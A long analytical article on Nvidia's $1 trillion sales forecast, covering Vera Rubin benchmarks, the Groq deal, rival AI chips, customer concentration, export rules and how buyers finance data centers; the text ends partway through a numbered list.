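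Ironwood's results are a more serious challenge to Huang's argument than AMD's. A customer with plenty of electricity can accept a slower chip if it is cheap enough, and Google can price its chips low because it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin.

### What has been measured for Vera Rubin

In March, Huang projected that, for the same power, Vera Rubin would produce ten times as many tokens as Blackwell in the most valuable price tier, or 35 times as many with the new Groq-based processors. Customers had no production systems on which to test either projection.

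CoreWeave published the first measurements of a Vera Rubin rack in July, reporting up to ten times the tokens per megawatt of a GB200 rack. It tested a pre-production Rubin rack using DeepSeek R1 and short requests, and compared it with a GB200 running software from 2025. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared the same Rubin measurements, which they had not verified, with Blackwell results from July 2026. In that comparison, Rubin's lead over a GB300 rack was about twofold at up to 100 tokens a second per user and about fourfold at 200. It reached 5.4-fold at 300 only because the GB300 could barely run that fast.

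Rubin also costs more to own and run. SemiAnalysis estimated its cost at $3.57 per GPU-hour, compared with $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. At ordinary speeds, the GB200's tokens cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's. That saving is enough to justify buying Rubin, but it is much smaller than the headline figures.

In August, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reported up to 30 times the output per megawatt of a GB300 rack and up to 35 times lower cost per token, using the AgentX sessions and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia made these measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them.

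Long coding sessions should suit Rubin, which has more memory and reads it much faster, so a larger gain than in CoreWeave's test is plausible. But "up to" refers to the best point on the curve, and the ratio can become very large where the older system is close to its limit. The gain in cost also exceeds the gain in power efficiency, which is odd because SemiAnalysis found the opposite in July. Nvidia may have used different cost assumptions or taken the two maximums from different speeds. The July comparison, which showed a gain of two to four times, is the better guide for typical inference with short requests.

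None of these tests compared Rubin with the rival chips it will face in 2027. In September, SemiAnalysis was still waiting to test AMD's MI455X rack, and it expected Google's next inference chip, the TPU v8i, to compete with Rubin.

### The Groq deal

In December 2025 Nvidia made a deal, reported at $20 billion, to license Groq's inference technology. Huang said in the keynote that Nvidia had also acquired the team that worked on the chip.

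A Rubin GPU stores a model's numbers in 288 gigabytes of memory beside it and has to fetch them for each new token. A Groq chip has only 500 megabytes of memory, but that memory is inside the chip and much faster. A compiler also schedules every calculation and movement of data before the model runs, so the Groq chip doesn't lose time scheduling them during the run.

Groq's chips trade memory capacity for speed. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes, or 2,000 Groq chips. The chips also need room for the stored results of long conversations. Huang said these limits had kept Groq from reaching the mainstream.

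Nvidia's solution is to divide the work between the two chips:

1. Rubin GPUs read the user's input and store the intermediate results.
2. For each new token, Rubin handles attention, the step in which the model looks back at those results.
3. Groq chips hold the model's feedforward layers, which then process the output of the attention step.
4. The chips exchange data over a fast Ethernet connection and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answer is complete.

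Huang advised customers that mostly need high total output to use only Vera Rubin. He suggested that customers with a lot of coding and other valuable work use Groq chips in about a quarter of their data centers.

By making the deal, Nvidia conceded that GPUs are poorly suited to the fastest inference. Huang said that at 1,000 tokens a second, rather than 400, even Nvidia's 72-GPU rack "runs out of steam", which he blamed on a lack of memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis found that delays between operations also slow GPUs down. In theory, the memory of an eight-GPU B200 server is fast enough to generate about 3,000 tokens a second for one user of the model GLM-5. In practice, GPUs are far slower, because they run each answer as thousands of small programs that take time to start and finish.

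Software can recover some of the lost speed. A program called TileRT combines the small programs into one that runs continuously. It reached 340 tokens a second on a B200 server, while the best conventional result was 181 on a GB300 rack. But it can serve only one request at a time, and its developers have to adapt it to each model. Xiaomi and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai use it for premium services.

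The market for such speed was still small in 2026. In May, Huang called chips of this type a niche product "for some time to come" and said premium tokens made up much less than 20% of the market. Sales of Groq-based racks don't count toward the $1 trillion, but they could protect sales that do, because a customer that wants a fast service can now add Groq chips to its Rubin racks instead of buying a separate system from a rival such as Cerebras.

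### The rivals' customers

Nvidia's profit margin gives its customers a strong reason to buy rival chips. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, put the price of a high-end Nvidia GPU at about $30,000 and Nvidia's margin at 75%, some 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. At that margin, the GPU costs Nvidia about $7,500 to supply. A rival with the same costs and a 55% margin could charge about $16,700. A cloud company that designs its own chip can save even more, though it has to pay for the design and the software.

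Google has gone furthest in competing with Nvidia. Ibarra and colleagues reported that Anthropic had committed to more than a million TPUs, buying over 400,000 and renting over 600,000 through Google's cloud. Anthropic uses them mainly for training but also for inference. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis identified Meta as another large TPU customer.

Amazon rents out its Trainium chips through AWS. By October 2025 it had almost 500,000 Trainium2 chips running in a project for Anthropic. SemiAnalysis planned to test Trainium3 in 2026 but had not included it in the August results, so there is less independent evidence about its performance than about Google's or AMD's chips.

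Broadcom mostly helps other companies build chips of their own design, including Google's TPUs and an OpenAI inference chip called Jalapeño. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2029. That month OpenAI also agreed to use 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and Meta made an agreement of the same size with AMD in February 2026.

Together these plans cover 22 gigawatts. At Huang's estimate of about $30 billion of Nvidia products per gigawatt, they would send $660 billion of sales to other suppliers, but most of that falls after 2027. AMD planned to begin with one gigawatt for each customer in the second half of 2026, using its first rack-scale system, Helios. SemiAnalysis expected only small volumes that year and full production in 2027, according to a summary of its research on SemiWiki. As with Nvidia's own plans with OpenAI, the announced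 capacity may not all be delivered.

The same companies keep buying from Nvidia. In May, Kress said AWS would add more than a million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, starting in 2026, and that Google would offer Rubin in its cloud. Cloud companies need Nvidia's GPUs partly because their customers have already written software for that hardware. The cloud companies are also building data centers faster than the supply of chips is growing, according to 虎嗅网. While that lasts, a TPU or Trainium chip may fill space that Nvidia had no GPU to fill.

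### Is Nvidia gaining share?

Estimates of Nvidia's share depend on what they count. In August 2026, Huxiu (虎嗅网) put Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at about 90%, but did not explain how it measured this. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia chips provided more than 60% of the total computing power of AI chips, with Google and Amazon chips making up much of the rest.

Both figures could be right. Measuring by spending raises Nvidia's share because its chips are expensive, while counting only chips sold on the open market leaves out most of the many chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI computing than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. The 60% figure is the better measure of Nvidia's position in inference because inference can run on any of these chips.

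On the May call, Huang told C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald that Nvidia was gaining share in inference "very, very quickly", but he gave no figures. His reasons were that more companies were developing leading models, that Nvidia had won business from Anthropic, and that Nvidia supplied almost all the inference chips in smaller clouds and companies' own data centers.

Anthropic is the strongest of these reasons. Huang said Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing had been "largely zero until just recently", so any large order would be a gain. The effect on the whole market is smaller, because the leading AI developers use only a minority of the world's AI computing. If Anthropic used 8% of it and moved from no Nvidia chips to 40%, Nvidia's overall share would rise by about 3 percentage points. Anthropic was also adding TPUs and Trainium chips, which would reduce the gain if they grew faster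 than the rest of the market.

The evidence from smaller clouds is ambiguous. In the quarter to April, Nvidia's sales outside the hyperscalers grew 31% from the previous quarter, while sales to hyperscalers grew 12%. That fits Huang's account, but hyperscaler sales would also grow more slowly if those companies were turning to their own chips. Over a longer period, the companies most likely to use their own chips gained market share. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised their combined share of AI computing from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

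Sales growth suggests that Nvidia was at least keeping up. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research said its data center revenue outside China grew about 120% over the year to April, and he expected hyperscalers' capital expenditure to rise 90% to 100% in 2026. AMD's data center revenue, which includes ordinary server processors, more than doubled to $6.7 billion in its most recent quarter as of late August. Nvidia's growth rate was similar, but its data center revenue was already $75 billion a quarter. Over a year, AMD's quarterly data center revenue had risen by more than $3 billion and Nvidia's by about $36 billion.

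Chen (2026) also reported in June that Nvidia's dominance was extending from training into inference, in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*. But Nvidia doesn't publish its inference revenue, and customers can switch GPUs from training to inference. Huang was probably right about the leading AI developers. For inference as a whole, the available figures are consistent with a small gain, no change or even a small loss in Nvidia's share.

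Nvidia does not need to gain share to meet its $1 trillion forecast. If 2026 sales are $350 billion, it needs $456 billion in 2027. Suppose that is 90% of what customers spend on such systems. If Nvidia's share fell to 80% and total spending stayed the same, its sales would be about $51 billion lower, or 5% of the three-year total. Losing that much share in one year would be unusually fast while chips are scarce, but it would push the total below $1 trillion if Nvidia were otherwise only just on course to reach it.

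## Who buys the systems

In the March keynote, Huang said the five largest hyperscalers accounted for 60% of Nvidia's business. The other 40% came from regional clouds, companies, factories, research centers and "sovereign" clouds, which countries set up to keep AI computing under their own control. He argued that this variety made demand resilient.

The hyperscalers rent out part of their equipment, often to AI developers, and Nvidia helps them find these customers. According to Nvidia's transcript, the company adapts its software to a start-up's product and then brings the start-up to a cloud company as a customer. Huang planned to bring AWS the business of OpenAI in 2026, which already rented from Microsoft and Oracle. Several hyperscalers can therefore be buying systems for the same developer, and all of them might order less if that developer ran out of money.

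Huang thought the hyperscalers took little risk, because so many AI companies wanted computing that someone would use any new capacity. That was true in 2026, when cloud providers had no idle Nvidia machines to rent out, but the hyperscalers' risk also depends on whether those users can pay.

### Hyperscalers and other buyers

The other buyers' share has grown since the keynote. The table combines a revenue history that NVIDIA published in August with the October figures in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

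| Quarter ending | Hyperscale, $ billion | Other data center buyers, $ billion | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 69% |
| January 2026 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 68% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 57% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 55% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 56% |

These shares depend on how Nvidia classifies its customers, which it changed during the year. In May, Nvidia had reported only $37.9 billion of hyperscale revenue for the April quarter, or 50% of the data center total. Under the May classification, hyperscale sales grew 12% from the previous quarter and other sales grew 31%, compared with 2% and 60% under the August classification. Huang's figure of 60% for the hyperscale share is between the 55% and 64% that the two classifications give for the year to January 2026.

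In August, Huang said customers other than the hyperscalers made up about half the business and were growing 100% a year, Gerut reported. Sales to them grew faster than that, rising 138% from a year earlier in the July quarter and 195% in the October quarter. The October increase was so large partly because these sales had fallen 5% in the quarter to October 2025. Sales to hyperscalers grew 102% in the July quarter and 71% in the October quarter.

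In NVIDIA's *Q2 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Kress expected buyers other than hyperscalers to provide most of the next quarter's growth, with hyperscale growth picking up only from November, but hyperscalers provided $11.4 billion of the $18.6 billion increase. According to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, Nvidia had too few systems for everyone and gave priority to customers with finished buildings and the money to use them. The quarterly split therefore shows which customers were ready to take delivery, and they may not be the ones that wanted the most systems.

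Most of the "other" revenue seems to come from neoclouds. Kress expected them to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. She said each gigawatt of Blackwell capacity includes $25 billion of Nvidia products, so the additional 5 gigawatts would include $125 billion. Nvidia's sales outside the hyperscalers will total roughly $170 billion for fiscal 2027 if it meets its guidance for the last quarter and the split stays the same.

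Ordinary companies buy much less. Over the year to July, car makers bought about $8 billion of equipment for their own sites, and financial, manufacturing and health care companies together bought $7 billion. The $15 billion total is 14% of sales outside the hyperscalers and about 5% of data center revenue. These companies make Nvidia's customer base somewhat more varied, but their purchases would not make up for even a modest cut in spending by the largest cloud companies.

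The two groups also overlap. Kress said neoclouds were growing partly because hyperscalers were renting from them to supplement their own data centers. If Microsoft rents a neocloud's racks, Nvidia counts the sale of those racks outside the hyperscale group, even though the money comes from a hyperscaler. The largest AI developers also began building their own data centers in the October quarter, and Nvidia puts those sales in the same group as the neoclouds.

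### Direct customers and final users

Nvidia's filings disclose when one direct customer accounts for a large part of revenue, but don't name it. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) reports three such customers in the filing for the half-year to July 2026, with 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue. In fiscal 2026, two large customers provided 36% of revenue, and in fiscal 2023 no customer reached 10%.

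At least some of these companies are probably server makers, which Nvidia counts as direct customers. Many servers are made in Taiwan, and Nvidia estimates in *Segment Information* that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from customers based there was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* suggested that Dell or Hon Hai might be among the three customers that contributed 44% of Nvidia's revenue, according to 龙's *三家客户贡献44%营收，英伟达越来越依赖大客户了*. Dell is large enough, with $16.4 billion of revenue from AI servers in its latest quarter. If a quarter of that went to other suppliers and Dell's own margin, Nvidia would receive about $12 billion, or 13% of its revenue for roughly the same three months.

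One set of racks can pass through several companies. Suppose Dell buys GPUs from Nvidia and builds racks for a neocloud, which rents them to Microsoft to serve OpenAI. Nvidia's direct customer is Dell, and Nvidia reports the sale outside the hyperscale group, even though the racks exist because OpenAI needs computing and Microsoft has committed to paying the rent.

For this reason, the 44% is a poor measure of final demand. If a cloud company dropped Dell, it could order the same Nvidia systems from another server maker. The 44% matters more for the money Nvidia is owed. In July, five customers owed Nvidia about $44 billion, or 70% of the $63 billion it was due. In January, three customers accounted for 56%.

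龙's article named Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX as large final buyers. It described Google and Amazon as less likely to be among the largest because they use so many of their own chips, but Amazon's August order makes that less convincing for Amazon.

In November, Nvidia expected the leading AI developers to account for about 15% of its data center revenue in fiscal 2027, or roughly $60 billion. This almost certainly includes machines that cloud companies bought to serve them, because the developers had only just begun to build their own sites. The share is likely to rise, since in August Kress expected about a quarter of the next year's business to come from just the AI developers that Nvidia supports financially.

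Other users include AI start-ups. Kress counted nearly 20 with annualized revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 in the last quarter of the previous year. But some of them, such as the maker of the programming tool Cursor, pay the leading developers to use their models, so part of the start-ups' computing spending goes to the same few companies.

### How much of the hyperscalers' budgets Nvidia needs

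On the August call, Kress said the top five hyperscalers were expected to make capital expenditures of nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. She did not say whether these figures came from the companies or from analysts. The 2026 figure is a plausible increase from the roughly $725 billion the hyperscalers had budgeted as of May. Reaching $1.3 trillion in 2027 would require a further increase of more than 60%, and the companies can still revise that figure.

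Nvidia's hyperscale revenue was $152 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2027. If hyperscale makes up the same share of the revenue Nvidia has forecast for the last quarter, the total for the year would be about $220 billion, or 27% of the $800 billion.

If Nvidia's 2026 sales were $350 billion, it would need $456 billion in 2027 to reach $1 trillion. At Huang's 60%, hyperscalers would have to provide $274 billion of that. The share of their budgets depends on how fast those budgets grow:

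| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2027 | Change from 2026 | Share Nvidia needs |
|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | None | 34% |
| $1 trillion | 25% | 27% |
| $1.3 trillion | 63% | 21% |

If Nvidia kept its 27% share of the hyperscalers' spending, it could meet its forecast with that spending at $1 trillion, well below $1.3 trillion. If the spending did not grow, Nvidia would need about a third of it, which would be hard to get while Google and Amazon were expanding production of their own chips.

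These shares are approximate. Nvidia's hyperscale group may include more than five companies. A cloud company's capital expenditure includes the server maker's margin, and the company may record a purchase in a different quarter than Nvidia records the sale. Amazon's total covers warehouses as well as data centers.

A large part of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure goes to buildings, power equipment and rival chips, so a 27% share for Nvidia is not as low as it may seem. In August, Huang valued Nvidia's part of a $60 billion, one-gigawatt Vera Rubin site at $40 billion, or two-thirds. If all Nvidia equipment went into sites like that, a 27% share would mean that about 41% of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure went into Nvidia-based data centers.

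His estimates are inconsistent, though. In March he had put the cost of an empty one-gigawatt site at about $40 billion, which would make the total $80 billion and Nvidia's share only half. On that basis, Nvidia-based sites would account for about 55% of the hyperscalers' spending. The $40 billion for Nvidia's products also includes Groq-based processors, which Huang excluded from his forecast.

### The largest named orders

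Amazon has announced the largest GPU purchases. In May, Kress said AWS would add more than a million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, and in August she announced "an additional 2 million", to be delivered from the quarter ending October 2026 through the quarter ending July 2028. AWS will also buy Vera processors, both in Rubin racks and separately. If the two million GPUs arrive at an even pace, AWS will have 1.5 million of them by January 2028, in time to count toward the $1 trillion.

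The value of Amazon's order for 1.5 million GPUs is uncertain because Nvidia has used the word "GPU" in different ways. In October 2025, Huang equated $500 billion of sales with 20 million GPUs, apparently counting each chip separately. At that price of $25,000 per GPU, the order would be worth about $38 billion. In August 2026, Kress equated 1.5 million GPUs with a 4.25-gigawatt site. At her figure of $40 billion per gigawatt, the order would be worth $170 billion, or about $113,000 per GPU. She was probably counting packages, each with two or more chips, and her figure includes processors and networking at newer prices. Amazon's order could therefore be from 4% to 17% of the $1 trillion.

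The 4.25-gigawatt site is the first stage of a campus in Ohio that SoftBank's energy business is developing for OpenAI. Nvidia has secured the land, power and buildings on the condition that the site uses only its systems. Kress expected the buildings to house several generations of Nvidia's machines over 20 years, so the campus could bring repeated sales, though most would come after 2027.

The campus is part of OpenAI's existing and planned commitments, which Kress put at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, to be deployed through 2030. That would be worth $300 billion at Blackwell's $25 billion per gigawatt and $480 billion at Vera Rubin's $40 billion. If OpenAI installed equal amounts each year from 2026 to 2030, 4.8 gigawatts, worth $120 billion to $190 billion, would fall within the forecast period. The true amount is probably lower, because sites of this size take years to build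 and power.

Adding OpenAI's announced gigawatts to Amazon's announced GPUs could count some machines twice, because OpenAI will rent some of its computing from AWS. Totals compiled from press releases are likely to contain a good deal of this double counting.

By August, Nvidia had purchase orders for Vera Rubin from every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and server maker, but Kress gave no quantities. By November, Vera Rubin racks were shipping to CoreWeave, Nebius, and the Google, Microsoft and Oracle clouds, according to secwatch.observer.

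### Government-backed purchases

Nvidia calls its business with governments and national projects sovereign AI. Revenue from it more than tripled year over year in both the July and October quarters. Kress gave only growth rates on the August call, so it is impossible to tell whether sovereign AI makes up a tenth or a third of sales outside the hyperscalers.

Governments often don't buy the machines themselves. Kress said most of these sales go through regional neoclouds, which receive land and power that a country "never would" give to a foreign hyperscaler. Her examples included Firebird in Armenia, Yotta and Neysa in India, Firmus in Australia and YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia. In Japan, the national AI company Noetra is working with Nvidia on a data center for creating open models. In Europe, public and research bodies are among the usual buyers of supercomputers, and Kress counted 35 new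 systems there that use Nvidia's chips.

Governments can have different reasons for buying than cloud companies do. A country that wants its own AI models may keep paying for a data center that makes little money, which would support Nvidia's sales in a commercial slump. But a regional cloud company that gets only land and power from its government still has to find paying customers.

Nvidia is working on 2 gigawatts of sites in Australia, with land, power and buildings due by the end of 2027. Filling them with Vera Rubin systems would take about $80 billion of Nvidia equipment. Since the buildings will be finished only at the end of the forecast period, little of that money is likely to count toward the $1 trillion.

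### The cloud companies' backlog

Nvidia's executives also point to the cloud industry's backlog of unfulfilled contracts, which grew from just over $2 trillion in August to $2.5 trillion in November, according to AlphaSense.

Contracts are better evidence of future demand than press releases, but the backlog can't be compared directly with the $1 trillion. Some contracts run for many years, and the money also pays for electricity, staff, storage and software. Some of the computing will run on rival chips, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

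Kress gave no breakdown by customer in August, so the share of the backlog that depends on OpenAI and Anthropic has to be estimated. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion a year. If the two companies had contracts to spend at that combined rate for five years, they would account for $450 billion, or 18% of the backlog. If their contracts were for three times as much, the share would be 54%.

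The higher share would be a serious risk. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. Contracts at three times its recent computing bill would cost $120 billion a year, which it could pay only if its revenue kept growing quickly or investors covered the difference. Kress herself said the leading developers were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support".

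If a developer failed to pay, the cloud company would still own the machines and could rent them to someone else. That would be easy at the prices of late 2026. Nvidia reported that some customers were renewing rentals of Hopper GPUs, by then two generations old, at up to twice the original price. But the failure of a company as large as OpenAI would put a lot of capacity on the market at once, which would give cloud companies less reason to order more systems.

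The backlog, the hyperscalers' budgets and Nvidia's orders are also closely connected. When OpenAI signs a contract with a cloud company, the backlog grows. The cloud company then raises its capital expenditure to build the data center and orders systems from Nvidia. One customer's plan raises all three figures, so together they are much weaker evidence of demand than three independent measures would be.

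### China and the export rules

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. It eased its policy in January 2026 for the H200, a Hopper-generation chip, but Blackwell and Vera Rubin are more advanced than the H200.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which sets US export controls, replaced its presumption of denying licenses with case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists testing by an independent US laboratory and proof of sufficient US supply among the conditions. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the volume shipped for use in the United States. If US customers received 100,000 H200s, for example, Chinese customers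 could receive at most 50,000.

Nvidia sold some Hopper chips to China under licenses. They brought in less than 1% of data center revenue in the July quarter and $2.4 billion, or about 2%, in the October quarter. By the November call, Nvidia had stopped shipping them, and it assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its guidance for the following quarter. The $1 trillion forecast excludes Hopper, so none of this affects it.

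The larger question for the forecast is how many Blackwell and Rubin systems outside China serve Chinese customers. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet without importing a chip. On 31 May, the Commerce Department clarified that companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent need a license wherever they are located (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). But legitimate data center operators could keep using equipment they already had, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). The guidance also did not stop Chinese companies from renting machines owned by others.

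The 16 November rule targets such rentals. Overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba have to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Exporters and data centers also have to check whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls their customers, even indirectly. Sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licenses, because the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to obtain the licenses, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

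ABC News reported that the rule took effect immediately, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the date as 19 November. At the time of its November call, Nvidia was still assessing the consequences.

Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents computing to Chinese companies, is under criminal investigation in the United States over possible illegal exports. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, which would be 1.2% of the $1 trillion even if all of it had been for Blackwell. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so most of the deals probably came too early to count toward the forecast.

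Sales to the five newly restricted countries could be larger, since they include projects with no known connection to diversion, such as YTL's in Malaysia. But while systems are scarce, a licensing delay would probably cost Nvidia little, because the company could send the racks to a customer elsewhere.

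## How the purchases are financed

The safest source of funding for Nvidia's sales is the hyperscalers' own income, followed by bonds, then by private loans to neoclouds and the money that AI developers raise from investors. Nvidia also supports some of the weaker buyers by investing in them, guaranteeing their rent or promising to pay for computing they cannot sell.

### The hyperscalers' cash and borrowing

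Operating cash is the money a business brings in after its running costs. A hyperscaler can spend this cash from advertising, shopping or existing cloud customers on GPUs without a lender's approval, even if the GPUs take years to pay for themselves.

But that income no longer covers the whole cost. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Bank of England had found the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. That is nearly two-fifths of the top five hyperscalers' likely capital expenditure of roughly $800 billion. Even if all the bond money went into data centers, about $500 billion would have to come from other sources, mostly operating cash and savings. Companies also use new bonds to repay old ones, so the share they pay from cash may be higher.

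Bonds are still a fairly safe source of money for Nvidia's customers. A hyperscaler repays them from all its businesses, and bondholders normally can't demand early repayment if they are disappointed with AI. The risk is that investors will want a much higher interest rate at the next bond sale, in which case the company may cut its plans for the following year.

Leases are a less visible form of debt. A hyperscaler promises to rent a data center that a property developer has yet to build, and the developer borrows against the promised rent. In February, Fortune (2026) cited a report by the rating agency Moody's that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet together had $662 billion of data center leases that had not begun and so were not yet on their balance sheets. The companies will pay this rent over many years, and will owe it even if they cut their AI spending.

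### Loans to neoclouds

Most neoclouds have no older business to pay for their data centers, so they depend on borrowing. Much of it is private credit, meaning loans that investment firms make directly instead of through a bank or a public bond sale. Lenders often take the GPUs as collateral. They also look at the borrower's contracts, because five years of rent from a customer such as Microsoft is a much better source of repayment than selling used GPUs.

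Suppose a neocloud builds a $6 billion data center with $4 billion of Nvidia products, the two-thirds share that Huang cited in August. It puts in $1.2 billion of its own money and borrows $4.8 billion, so each dollar of its own money supports more than $3 of Nvidia's sales. Interest on the loan would be $432 million a year at 9%, or $240 million at 5%, which is about the rate Nvidia pays on the ten-year bonds it sold in June. A guarantee from a company with Nvidia's credit can lower the neocloud's rate toward 5%, and the lender may not make the loan without one.

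In its filing for the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) said that neoclouds and AI developers lack investment-grade financing, which lenders reserve for borrowers that are unlikely to default. It warned that this could delay their data centers and slow Nvidia's growth.

In August, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements for financing platforms that would raise more than $500 billion from other investors. Its named partners, Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, would assess the risks and provide the money. If Nvidia's share is two-thirds, as Huang has said, $500 billion of data centers would contain about $330 billion of Nvidia products. But Nvidia said only that the money would come "over time", and the agreements may never become final.

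### Money raised by AI developers

AI developers pay for computing partly from revenue and partly by selling shares to investors. They don't have to repay this money, so they cannot default on it. But a developer that spends more than it earns has to keep finding new investors, who can lose interest quickly. This makes investors' money the least reliable source of funding for Nvidia's sales.

Developers vary in how much they depend on investors. Anthropic's annualized revenue in October was about twice its recent computing bill, though it also has staff and other costs.

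Nvidia has become one of the main investors in this market. In the six months to July 2026, it added $31 billion of stakes in private companies, compared with less than $1 billion in the same period of 2025. Not all of this went to AI developers, but the total is more than half of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

### Nvidia's investments and payment terms

Nvidia holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It announced its investment in Anthropic together with a technology partnership under which Anthropic was expanding its use of Nvidia systems in Microsoft's cloud.

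Nvidia's stakes in other companies were worth a total of about $40 billion in January 2026 and $99 billion in July. Nvidia added $35 billion through net purchases, and the stakes gained $24 billion in value. These gains made up a sixth of Nvidia's pre-tax profit for the half-year, but they are not revenue and do not count toward the $1 trillion sales forecast.

The $99 billion overstates Nvidia's support for its customers, because it includes stakes in companies such as the chipmaker Intel. It also overstates how much cash Nvidia could raise quickly, because about half of the stakes were in private companies and short-term restrictions on selling applied to $37 billion of the publicly traded shares. Nvidia had promised to invest another $25 billion, most of it by January 2027, if certain conditions were met.

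Nvidia also allows investment-grade customers with large projects more time to pay, from 90 days to a year. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, the average time customers took to pay rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter. At that quarter's rate of sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of additional credit. The risk is fairly low because these buyers have good credit, but Nvidia counts the sale at delivery, so longer terms can make revenue grow faster than cash. Partly because of this and partly because of tax payments, operating cash flow fell from $50 billion to $24 billion that quarter.

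Nvidia also received $15.6 billion in advance payments from customers in the half-year, double the amount a year earlier. It had already earned most of this by delivering products, and held only $2.8 billion in advance payments in July.

### Promises to use or rent computing

In the quarter ending in July, Nvidia began making a new kind of deal with some neoclouds. The neocloud buys Nvidia systems, and Nvidia promises to pay for any of the computing that other customers don't want. These promises typically last six years and totaled $36 billion in July.

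For example, a neocloud might buy $4 billion of racks under such a deal. Nvidia books $4 billion of revenue when it delivers them. If other customers rent half the capacity, Nvidia has to pay only for the other half, which it can use for its own research or try to resell. If the neocloud later finds a customer willing to pay more, it can take the capacity back from Nvidia. Nvidia may also receive a share of what outside customers pay.

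Nvidia therefore records a sale now, while any loss comes later and is recorded as a cost. The possible loss is modest by Nvidia's standards. Even if no outside customer rented anything, its payments would peak at about $8 billion in fiscal 2029, compared with operating profit of $64 billion in the July quarter alone. But the deals make the neoclouds less careful buyers, because Nvidia bears much of the risk that they build too much.

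Nvidia has also signed leases on data centers, and its commitments for leases and cloud services have three parts:

| Commitment in July 2026 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | $29 billion | Nvidia's own research, including its open AI models |
| Data center leases for Nvidia | $25 billion | Designing and testing its products |
| Data center leases for others | $20 billion | Nvidia expects to hand these over to other companies |

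The total of $74 billion had risen to $102 billion by October. It doesn't include the $36 billion promised to neoclouds.

Only the last $20 billion is plainly support for customers. These leases last about 15 years and should start in fiscal 2028 or 2029, and Nvidia has to pay the rent if nobody takes them over. The $29 billion is harder to classify, since Nvidia rents the computing from cloud companies that also buy its chips, but it needs large amounts of computing for research. This commitment has also grown slowly. It was already $26 billion in October 2025, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*.

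### How the Ohio guarantee works

Nvidia's largest guarantee is for OpenAI's 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio, which SoftBank's energy business, SB Energy, is developing. Nvidia published a template of the guarantee with its July filing, with many terms removed.

SB Energy's companies own the site and pay for construction, partly with borrowed money. They also arrange the electricity supply and grid upgrades. An OpenAI subsidiary will rent the buildings for 20 years and pay for power, and OpenAI has guaranteed those payments. Nvidia adds a second guarantee, capped at $105 billion for the whole campus. In return, the site will use only Nvidia systems for 20 years, with limited exceptions.

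The guarantee does not cover the computers, which are a separate purchase. Nvidia estimates that filling the campus with computers once would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. It has not said who will buy them. If a cloud company or a financing company buys the systems and leases them to OpenAI, Nvidia books the revenue when control passes to that buyer, long before OpenAI has made most of its lease payments. The contract also has rules for equipment that Nvidia owns on the site. If Nvidia leased machines directly to OpenAI, the timing of its revenue would depend on the terms of the lease.

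The first of nine phases should be ready in fiscal 2029, which begins on 31 January 2028. The Ohio sales will therefore contribute little or nothing to the $1 trillion, even though the guarantee dates from August 2026.

If OpenAI stopped paying its rent or became insolvent, the process would be as follows:

1. SB Energy notifies Nvidia of the missed payment. Nvidia may pay it on OpenAI's behalf but doesn't have to.
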